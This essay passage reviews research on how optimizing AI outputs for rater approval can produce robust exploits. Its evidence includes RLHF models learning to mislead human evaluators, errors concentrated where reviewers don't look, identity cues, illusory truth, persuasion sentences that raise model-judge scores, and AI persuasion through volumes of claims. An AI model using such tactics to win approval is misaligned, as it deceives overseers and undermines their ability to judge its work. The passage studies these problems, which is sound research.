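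People also differ in how susceptible they are. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) analyzed adversarial schedules in two of the same kinds of task and classed 36 percent of people as resistant. A model fitted to people's earlier behavior predicted who would be susceptible, with a correlation of −0.60. But these tasks are all simple, repetitive games in which the adversary controls rewards or timing. Participants don't read arguments, and neither group of researchers reworded anything to see whether the influence survived.

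In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small language models on two tasks with known answers, then had people judge the outputs without seeing the answers. In the reading task, 35 raters were shown an argument from the model and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

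Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. In the programming task, it rose from 30 to 48 percent.

Training also changed the kinds of error. Before training, the model might defend one option at the start of a wrong answer and the other at the end, which raters noticed. After training, wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the raters wrote. One of these passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent and was easier to recognize as wrong.

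We would expect this pattern if optimization removes the errors that raters check for and leaves the rest. But each rater saw a question only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wrong answers would have survived an invariance check.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that training had cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When they re-ran the experiment with one of the two reading-task reward models, a newer language model, full passages and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed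 near chance but did not fall.

The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, and the programming results have milder problems of the same kind. The critics don't dispute that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in real products. Wen's team argued, in a reply printed with a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that many companies shorten inputs to save computing power. They added that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real raters, who don't have time to check a long source.

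The criticism greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It also suggests that the result depends on whether the reward model can compare an answer with the passage. When it could, correct answers scored higher, and the language model became more accurate. Verdicts without an answer key probably fall somewhere between the two setups. A rater can check some of the claims in the memo about the water mains but has to take others on trust.

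### Errors where reviewers don't look

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to proposals to have AI agents do much of the research on making advanced AI safe, with people reviewing it. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, but argue that the research could still be convincing and badly wrong, because training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those "that human reviewers are least likely to catch".

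Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of an AI system's honesty reveals about its behavior elsewhere. Scientists also make errors of judgment, but later experiments usually expose them. Bowkis and colleagues think correction may come too late in AI safety, since a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

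They give further reasons to expect errors that are hard to spot. An AI agent may make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Agents built from the same model may also share a mistake, so ten reassuring papers could provide little more evidence than one. An invariance check on any one of those papers wouldn't reveal that they share a false assumption.

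This is an argument, not an experimental result, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch. It also doesn't require the total number of errors to rise. In the invented example, the first check removed more than two-thirds of the exploits, but most of those left were robust. Whether reviewers end up better or worse off depends on both how many errors remain and how well hidden they are.

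### Whether robustness favors real reasons

The example may give too pessimistic a picture of what replaces the exploits that a check removes. Each change a tester adds can shrink the set of exploits that work but not enlarge it, because an exploit that survives both rewording and reordering must also survive rewording alone. Sound reasons, such as the memo's figures on repair costs, usually survive these changes. Once clever wording no longer wins approval, the easiest way for an optimizer to win it may therefore be to write better memos.

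In the example, training eliminated 250 wording-dependent exploits. If sound memos replace all of them, exploits fall from 18 to 11 percent of the memos that pass. The check keeps its value only if no more than about 27 percent of the replacements are robust exploits. Above that, the approved memos are worse than they were before the system adapted.

In the corrected version of Wen's experiment, accuracy improved a lot once the reward model had the information to recognize a right answer, which gives the optimist some support. Honest work is probably easier than finding an exploit when the system is able to do the task and raters can check much of the result. But when the task is too hard for the system to do well, or raters can barely check the result, a robust exploit could be much easier to find than a sound answer.

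Adversarial images offer another argument for optimism. An attack that fools many differently built models must exploit something they share, and people may respond to it too. The images that Elsayed and colleagues designed to fool ten models at once also swayed volunteers under time pressure. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* also found that such patterns influence people, though far less than they influence machines. If the most robust attacks look most like what they imitate, the most robust persuasion might most resemble good reasoning.

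But the resemblance can be shallow. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* discusses an image that contains a fluorescent orange curve and that a network confidently labels a volcano. People may well see why a network would give that label, but a lighter, a missile or a table lamp could also have such a curve. An argument can likewise have surface features of good reasoning, such as numbers and a confident structure, and still be wrong.

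When the classifier didn't label the turtle a rifle, it often chose "revolver" or "holster" instead, so the pattern had something gun-like about it to the classifier from nearly every angle. People still saw a turtle. Making the attack robust to changes of viewpoint made it more reliable against this classifier, but no more meaningful to other judges.

Rewording a memo for the same raters is like photographing the turtle from more angles. Showing the memo to raters with different backgrounds, or to a model judge that is built differently, is closer to attacking several models at once, and should rule out exploits that rely on one group's peculiarities. An exploit of a weakness that all the judges share would still work. People could easily see that the classifier was wrong about the turtle only because they don't share its weakness. If all human raters share a weakness, there may be nobody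 who can spot the mistake.

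## Appeals to identity and motivated reasoning

Group loyalty is the leading candidate for a weakness that an invariance check would miss. Rewording a memo, reordering it or waiting a few days doesn't change where its reader comes from, and party membership is nearly as stable. Morris (2020), in *Donald Trump changed the GOP. But has he weakened it?*, noted that most Americans who were Republicans or Democrats in 2016 had stuck with their party. If a rater approves an output because it seems to come from their own side, the approval should last about as long as the loyalty does.

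This inference assumes that the rater notices the cue every time and gives it the same weight. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on American politics, where researchers can easily swap one party label for another.

### From a label to a verdict

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Psychologists call it identity-protective cognition when people want a conclusion because it keeps their beliefs in line with their group's.

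1. A cue tells the reader which side a claim belongs to. The cue could be a party label, a leader's name or a familiar turn of phrase.
2. One conclusion becomes more welcome than the other, because disagreeing with the group threatens the reader's place in it or their sense of who they are.
3. The reader forms a quick first impression of the evidence.
4. If the impression suits them, they stop there. If it doesn't, they look harder and often find a flaw.
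5. They reach a verdict from evidence that they have checked unevenly, so it seems to them that the evidence decided the matter.

A reworded memo would give this reader new sentences to check, but they would check them just as unevenly.

### One welfare plan, two party labels

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. For some, the plan was generous: it paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance and food stamps. For others, it was harsh, paying $250 a month for at most a year and a half, without food stamps. The report also said either that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. Cohen had picked students with strong political views, and analyzed the answers of 72 of them. Their average support, on a scale from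 1 to 7, was:

| Plan | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favor | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favor | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals backed the harsh plan when Democrats did, and conservatives backed the generous plan when Republicans did. The party label changed support by 2.3 points among liberals and 2.8 among conservatives, more than twice the typical spread of ratings within a group.

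The students could tell the plans apart. In a second experiment, liberals who saw no party label preferred the generous plan, rating it 4.75 against 3.31 for the harsh one. Liberals who saw labels rated a harsh Democratic plan 5.00 and a generous Republican plan 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed the label as much as those who said they knew little.

The reports also quoted politicians from both parties, so the students may have responded to the politicians' arguments rather than to the party label. Cohen therefore ran a small follow-up without the quotes. Among 29 liberals, support for the generous plan averaged 5.20 without a label and 4.07 when the report said that Democrats opposed it. The gap was 1.1 points, compared with about 1.6 points for the same plan when the report included quotes, so the label alone seems to account for most of the effect.

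In Cohen's last experiment, students wrote editorials about a job-training program, which they believed would go to a policy institute. When the report had no party label, 76 percent of liberals wrote in favor of the program. When it said that Democrats opposed the program, 29 percent did. If we count a favorable editorial as approval, the absence of that label had a force of 0.47.

The two groups also described the program differently. Of the liberals who read that Democrats opposed it, 54 percent wrote mostly about harsh features such as menial labor, compared with 16 percent of the others. Cohen concluded that the label changed what people took the program to be, more than how they judged a given set of features. This can happen without the uneven checking in step 4, because a reader can picture a different program and still judge it fairly.

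The students noticed hardly any of this. They rated the details of the program as the biggest influence on their own view (5.58 out of 7) and gave the position of party lawmakers only 3.43. They thought lawmakers had much more influence on other Democrats (5.24) and on Republicans (5.61). Telling raters what moved them and seeing whether they withdraw the verdict may therefore fail to expose an exploit, because a rater who is sure that the label made no difference will see no reason to withdraw it.

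These were small experiments on students at American universities. The reports also gave both parties' positions at once, so Cohen could not separate loyalty to one party from dislike of the other.

### The same numbers, about skin cream and gun control

Nobody can say which of Cohen's students were wrong about the welfare plan. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) used a question with a correct answer, showing people results from an invented study of a skin cream.

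| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Patients who used the cream did worse than those who didn't, with 74.8 percent getting better compared with 83.6 percent. Many people still conclude that the cream works, because they notice that 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the column headings swapped, which reverses the correct answer, and others saw the same numbers presented as results from a gun control study. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) report in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that only 41 percent of participants got the problem right.

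The quick reading is wrong in every version of the task. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, but at first glance gun control seems to have increased it. A supporter of gun control dislikes that impression and works out the percentages, while an opponent likes it, stops there and gets the answer wrong. When the headings are swapped, the opponent checks and the supporter doesn't.

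Checking only helps people who can do the calculation. The theory therefore predicts that skill with numbers, or numeracy, will widen the gap between the two sides. Kahan and colleagues found that more numerate people did substantially better than others on the skin cream problem but, as predicted, were more polarized on gun control.

If this is right, choosing more skilled raters could make matters worse. It is less clear that the result involves motivated reasoning. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues that the mechanism Kahan describes involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. In the gun control example, the supporter calculates correctly and the opponent doesn't calculate at all, so what they want affects whether they calculate but doesn't distort the calculation.

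### Replications

Most replications have found that people read the table better when the correct answer suits their politics. The claim that numeracy strengthens this effect has held up poorly.

Some early replications found the numeracy effect. Connor and colleagues describe two: a repeat of the experiment by two of its original authors with 1,596 new participants, and an Australian version about climate change with 504. Sources disagree about how to classify *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021). *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among studies that did not find the effect, whereas Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class its results as mixed.

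Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people, most of them British. Some saw the skin cream version, and the rest saw the same numbers presented as evidence on whether a stricter border policy reduces radicalization among immigrants. When the data favored the stricter policy, people with egalitarian views were less likely to answer correctly, and people with hierarchical views were more likely to. More numerate people were not more polarized, but the researchers had planned for 1,600 participants and could have missed a modest effect. Everyone also spent ten minutes researching their topic online beforehand, yet only 40 percent got the border question right.

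Stagnaro and colleagues ran the most convincing test. Kahan and others had suggested that some replications failed because they used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, so Stagnaro's team used 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent Americans. One of the original authors had already confirmed that the panel was suitable. Each person answered a question about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

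People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was 19 points among less numerate people and only 2 points among more numerate people. This is the opposite of the original finding, although the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

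Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, tested whether money would make people more careful. They showed 3,050 Americans a table about mask mandates and offered two-thirds of them a dollar for the correct answer. The offer did not improve accuracy overall. Without the offer, people were about 9 points more accurate when the data were fairly welcome than when they were fairly unwelcome (one standard deviation either side of neutral), much as in Stagnaro's experiment.

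Chung and colleagues also varied the order of the survey. Welcome data raised accuracy when the numeracy questions came after the table, but made no difference when the questions came first. Perhaps a few math problems prompted people to calculate. The contrast could partly be luck, since an effect can appear in only one half of a sample by chance. But if it is real, the influence of identity on this task depends on what the rater was doing a few minutes earlier, and an invariance check that asks again when the rater is in a different state of mind could reveal it.

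Sometimes the influence doesn't appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about lockdowns, masks and vaccines, and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans.

An advantage of 9 points is a force of about 0.09, far below the 0.47 in Cohen's editorials. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that people can work out the right answer from the table. If so, identity would matter most for verdicts that developers can't check against an answer key.

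### Leaders and arguments

If identity takes over people's reasoning, a good argument should lose its effect once people learn that their leader disagrees with it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. According to Rand and Tappin's account of the study for MIT IDE, a research center on the digital economy, more than 5,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden each gave their opinion on five issues. Before giving each opinion, they read their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither.

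Some Trump voters read that a 2014 Senate report had found that techniques such as waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of them also learned that Trump had endorsed these techniques.

Let c be the effect of the leader's position alone and m the effect of the message alone. Then

effect of both together = c + m + i,

where i is whatever the two do in combination that they don't do separately. If loyalty made people ignore the argument, i would cancel much of m. Tappin and colleagues found no evidence of this. The leader's position changed attitudes, often by more than the message did, but the message worked about as well with it as without it. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results blind and ran further checks, which the results survived. This makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but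 it isn't the same as repeating the survey with new people.

The finding counts against steps 4 and 5, since people don't seem to have scrutinized unwelcome arguments so hard that they dismissed them. But it doesn't make identity a less likely exploit. The term i measures both how much the leader's position weakens the argument's effect and how much the argument weakens the effect of the leader's position. If i is zero, a rater who reads an excellent argument is still swayed by their leader as much as before. An invariance check can't detect an influence that adds a fixed amount to every verdict.

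Other research also suggests that leaders have a strong influence. *Can Leaders Persuade?* compared people's responses to speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump with responses to versions recorded by an actor. Even with the words held constant, the leaders changed people's beliefs if the message was unexpected and the listener considered the leader reliable. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, by Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, found a similar effect outside experiments. Finnish voters' views on welfare shifted in response to reforms that their own party had started.

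NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes two large experiments that Ryan McKay and a colleague ran on American adults. Giving people factual details about a policy made them less likely to follow their party, but getting them to think harder made no measurable difference. Asking raters to think harder may therefore achieve little.

This seems to conflict with Tappin's result, since here the information did weaken the cue. The kind of information may explain the difference. If people use a party's position to guess what a policy contains, describing the policy leaves them less to guess, whereas an argument against it may not. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Cohen's students saw the monthly payments and still followed their party. The NOMIS article adds that the effect varied by issue, and that some people may use the details to work out what their group would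 think.

### When following your side is reasonable

People who follow their party's lead may simply be learning from a source they trust. Druckman and McGrath made this case in 2019 about opinions on climate change, where apparent motivated reasoning can be hard to distinguish from an honest attempt to be accurate by people who trust different sources. The argument rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

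odds after = odds before × P(party supports the plan | good plan) ÷ P(party supports the plan | bad plan)

Suppose two people think a welfare plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and then learn that Democrats support it. One believes that Democrats support 80 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones, so this person now thinks the plan is 80 percent likely to be good. The other believes that Democrats support 40 percent of good plans and 60 percent of bad ones, and now thinks it is 40 percent likely to be good. The same information moved them in opposite directions, though neither made an error in reasoning or needed to want a particular answer.

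Some of the evidence fits this account well. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a person who treats a leader's position and an argument as separate pieces of evidence will add their effects, which is roughly what Tappin and colleagues found. The account also predicts that a party will be more persuasive when it supports something unexpected. Cohen's students, liberals and conservatives combined, gave a plan with Republican support an average rating of 4.94 if it was generous and 3.70 if it was harsh. Cohen suggests that people may trust speakers who go against their own usual bias, and the speeches by Obama and Trump produced a similar pattern.

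The account explains the results from Kahan's table less well, because the question was what the numbers showed, and trust in a party is irrelevant to that. A defender could reply that it is sensible to double-check a result that contradicts what you already believe. Stagnaro and colleagues tested this by adjusting for people's earlier beliefs about each policy, and the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Survey answers measure beliefs imperfectly, so the true drop could be larger. It seems likely that both accounts are partly right, and that trust explains more of the response to leaders than of the errors in arithmetic.

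The choice between these accounts matters less for raters than it might seem. If a party's support does indicate that a plan serves a person's values, it is relevant to the verdict, and a rater who follows it is not being exploited. (A rater who knowingly prefers their own side raises a separate question.) But the ratio in the formula has to be accurate. Suppose a rater has seen equal numbers of sound and unsound memos, and a local voice was four times as common in the sound ones because the people who wrote that way knew the pipes. Now an optimizer learns that this voice wins approval and uses it in every memo. The voice is then equally common in sound and unsound memos, so the correct ratio is 1. A rater who still uses 4 will move, without any evidence, from 50 to 80 percent confidence that a memo is sound.

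That is an exploit even though the rater reasons correctly from past experience. It would also pass an invariance check, because the rater's trust in local people doesn't depend on the wording of a memo. A rater who is only trying to be accurate should stop giving weight to the voice after learning that every memo has it, but one who is protecting an identity might not.

### Varying the message and the messenger together

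An experiment can show that an appeal to identity is framing-robust only if it varies both the appeal and the wording. Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, a survey of 2,123 American voters. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight or letting more heat escape, and few people already had strong views on it. Each voter read five short descriptions of someone discussing the technology. The speaker was a researcher or podcaster aligned with one of the parties, and presented the technology as an addition to cutting emissions, as a substitute, or as a temptation to put off the cuts.

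On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a speaker from their own side 1.03 points more than one from the other side, and Democrats 1.26 points more. Support for the technology rose much less, by 0.37 points among Republicans and 0.41 among Democrats. How the speaker presented the technology hardly affected support in either party, although Democrats had less trust in speakers who called it a substitute. The main patterns held when only the first description each person read was analyzed, and they didn't differ significantly between fast and slow respondents.

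This gives some support to the idea that the effect of identity survives reframing, but the three presentations make different claims, so they aren't rewordings of one message. The reported effect of the speaker's party is also an average over all three, so we can't tell from it whether the effect is larger for one presentation than for another.

Cohen's job-training experiment included a similar comparison. Some reports defended the program with vague appeals to economic and ethical principles, and others with scientific evidence that it worked. Students rated the scientific arguments as equally strong whether or not Democrats opposed the program. But students who read those arguments were no more willing to support the program against their party's wishes than students who read the vague version. The party label therefore kept its influence with both kinds of argument. However, the experiment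 divided only 49 students among four versions, so it could easily have missed a difference.

None of these experiments tested paraphrases of one message, with and without the appeal to identity, on the same people on different days, so the claim that such appeals are a framing-robust exploit is still partly an inference. There is good evidence that group cues change people's verdicts on many subjects without their noticing. The effect plausibly survives rewording, which changes neither the cue nor the group. Its stability over time is more doubtful, because even long-time members don't think about their group during every task, and the experiment on mask mandates suggests that a few math questions may be enough to put it out of mind.

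The effect of an appeal to identity also depends on its audience. *Endorsements vs. information* tested messages about COVID-19 and found that endorsements from partisan figures often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and that Trump's endorsement polarized them. An optimizer whose raters come from both parties may therefore gain little from sounding like either party, unless it can tailor its outputs to each rater. It would do better to appeal to a loyalty that all its raters share, as in the town with the old water mains, where everyone who scores the memo is a local.

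## Mental shortcuts and the sheer number of claims

Almost everyone uses mental shortcuts, such as trusting a statement because it sounds familiar, whereas an appeal to a group works only on people who identify with it. This makes shortcuts good targets for an optimizer whose raters have little else in common. Rewording a statement weakens the effect of some shortcuts much more than others.

### Linda and the repeated statement

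Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, bright and outspoken, studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice. They asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. If B means that she is a bank teller and F that she is an active feminist, then

P(B and F) = P(B) × P(F | B) ≤ P(B),

because P(F | B) is at most 1. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description can't be the more likely one. Yet 85 percent of people ranked it higher, according to *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*. This mistake is known as the conjunction fallacy. It could also affect a rater reading the memo about the water mains, since "a main will burst next winter after a hard frost" may sound more likely than "a main will burst next winter".

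The fallacy persists under some changes to the question. When people rated each description from 1 to 9 instead of ranking them, 82 percent still made the mistake, and the average ratings were 5.6 for the feminist bank teller and 3.5 for the bank teller. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* reports that the fallacy appears in many populations and kinds of task. However, it often shrinks when the question uses frequencies, asking how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. This wording probably makes it easier to notice that the second group is part of the first. An invariance check that restated probabilities as frequencies would often catch the fallacy, but one that only changed the rating scale could miss it.

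The illusory truth effect is harder to remove by rewording. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate a mix of old and new statements, and tend to rate the old ones as truer. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for a bias towards positive results in small studies, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a fairly small effect.

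| Condition | Effect, in standard deviations | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated in the same words | 0.36 | 350 |
| Repeated in different words | 0.63 | 16 |
| Rated immediately | 0.46 | 135 |
| Rated later the same day | 0.33 | 138 |
| Rated within a week | 0.36 | 47 |
| Rated after more than a week | 0.25 | 41 |
| Judged for truth on first reading | 0.10 | 78 |
| Used in an unrelated task on first reading | 0.42 | 213 |

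Rewording didn't significantly change the effect. The larger figure for reworded statements comes from only 16 estimates and could be due to chance. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, describe an experiment by Silva and colleagues in which reading a statement raised ratings for a paraphrase that shared hardly any of its wording and lowered ratings for rephrased contradictions.

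Mikell and Powell's experiments suggest that the influence spreads to claims people haven't read. They showed people false statements, such as that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, and warned them that some were false. People later gave lower ratings to true statements that conflicted with what they had read, such as that the shuttle Columbia disintegrated in 2003. The effect was small but appeared in all three experiments.

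The illusory truth effect seems to occur even in people who know the facts (*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, 2015). In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that ratings of truth rose with the number of repetitions.

Raters have some protection against the effect of repetition because their job is to judge what they read. When people judged a statement's truth on first reading, repetition had little effect on their later ratings. But Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to disappear after about two days. An invariance check could therefore make false claims more convincing, since a rater who reads four versions of a memo on different days also reads each of its false claims four times. Using a new rater for each version would avoid this, but it would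 mix differences between raters with the effect of the wording.

### Seven ways to persuade a model judge

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether irrelevant persuasion also works on model judges. They had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six math datasets, then added persuasive sentences to the solutions. Fourteen model judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without the persuasion. The math was the same in both versions, so the difference in scores directly measures the force of the persuasion.

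The researchers tried seven techniques and wrote five sentences for each. The table covers the four judges in their main results. Each judge scored all six sets, which gives 24 cases per technique.

| Technique | What the added sentence conveys | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and hopes for fairness in return | 23 | 2.34% |
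| Consistency | The judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% |
| Identity | Approving the solution suits a model built for logic | 20 | 2.33% |
| Authority | A math expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | The judge is perceptive enough to see the solution's merit | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | About 93 percent of people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | The writer did their best in difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

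The last column includes only cases in which the score rose, so it overstates the typical effect. Even so, the rises are small, since a 3.55 percent increase on a score of 3.5 is about 0.12 points.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but the techniques lowered GPT-4o's scores in 28 of 42 cases. Its scores fell on all six sets in response to the claim that 93 percent of people agreed. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o gave the wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 3.3 even without persuasion. This may be partly because the instructions also asked it to judge clarity and completeness.

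The influence was hard to remove in further tests on one of the judges, Qwen 2.5 14B. Telling it to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not of appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking it to explain its reasoning first tended to make the influence stronger, because the persuasive language carried over into the explanation. When the judge compared two solutions, adding an appeal to consistency to one of them raised its win rate from 36 to 42 percent. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, so a preference for one position can't explain the increase.

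We learn less about rewording from the experiment, because Hwang and colleagues didn't report separate results for the five sentences within each technique. One or two sentences may account for most of a technique's effect. All 14 judges date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better at detecting the incorrect math.

### Searching for what persuades people

Hwang and colleagues chose their techniques in advance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared many more methods and also used an optimizer to search for persuasive replies. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models, which argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final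 ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible changed opinions by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence changed them by 10.6 points. Two techniques that psychologists had recommended did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before offering arguments. Personalization (giving the model information about the person) added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

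Hackenburg and colleagues optimized for persuasion using best-of-N sampling. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people would change their minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With two open-weight Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points on average. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Selection also added about one checkable claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Neither change was a target, since the reward model predicted only changes of opinion.

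The same pattern appeared with other methods. When told to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent of its claims were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model and methods used. These changed opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22 claims on average, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate.

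However, the false claims don't seem to have been especially persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Training a model to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making it less persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a side effect of producing so many claims.

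Some of the influence lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original change.

### Debaters against a slowed-down AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later set of experiments, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

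Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practiced against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply, which averaged about 54 words, while the AI produced about 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its advantage over the coached debaters then disappeared (0.0 points, margin of error about 1.7), and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The people it talked to rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood also fell, but only about half as much.

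The limits changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims was responsible. But there is other evidence that it was. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion when plotted on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

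But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54 percent increase, which implies a total of fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or used them better.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't show why extra claims help. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person. Or people might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The last explanation is a mental shortcut, while the first two could involve weighing the evidence.

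### Why a paraphrase keeps every false claim

Suppose an optimizer writes a new memo in favor of replacing the town's water mains, with 37 claims about burst rates, repair bills and the experience of neighboring towns. Many of the claims are plausible but false, and the rater has no time to look them up. A faithful paraphrase must keep all 37, and they also remain if the memo is reordered or the rater rereads it a week later. The claims should therefore be about as persuasive in every version.

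This exploit may survive rewording even better than an appeal to local identity. Someone who rewords a sentence about "anyone who has really lived in this town" might weaken its tone by accident. But a false burst rate is part of the meaning the tester wants to preserve, so a more careful paraphrase is more certain to keep it.

A single false burst rate is a mistake, but a large number of claims is a candidate exploit because people may give credit for each one whether or not it is true. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up".

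A large number of claims also makes each false one harder to find. Suppose the memo's argument depends on one false claim, and the rater has time to check three claims chosen at random. The chance of checking the false one is 25 percent if the memo makes 12 claims and 8 percent if it makes 37.

An invariance check improves these odds if the rater chooses three new claims at random each time. Over four readings, the chance of checking the false claim at least once rises to 68 percent for the shorter memo but only 29 percent for the longer one. A rater who finds the error will probably reject that version, so the memo will fail the invariance check because of a real error. In practice, raters would mostly check the claims that look suspicious. This would help against a careless writer, but an optimizer that searches for approval will tend to avoid false claims that look suspicious.

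### Trusting what you can't check

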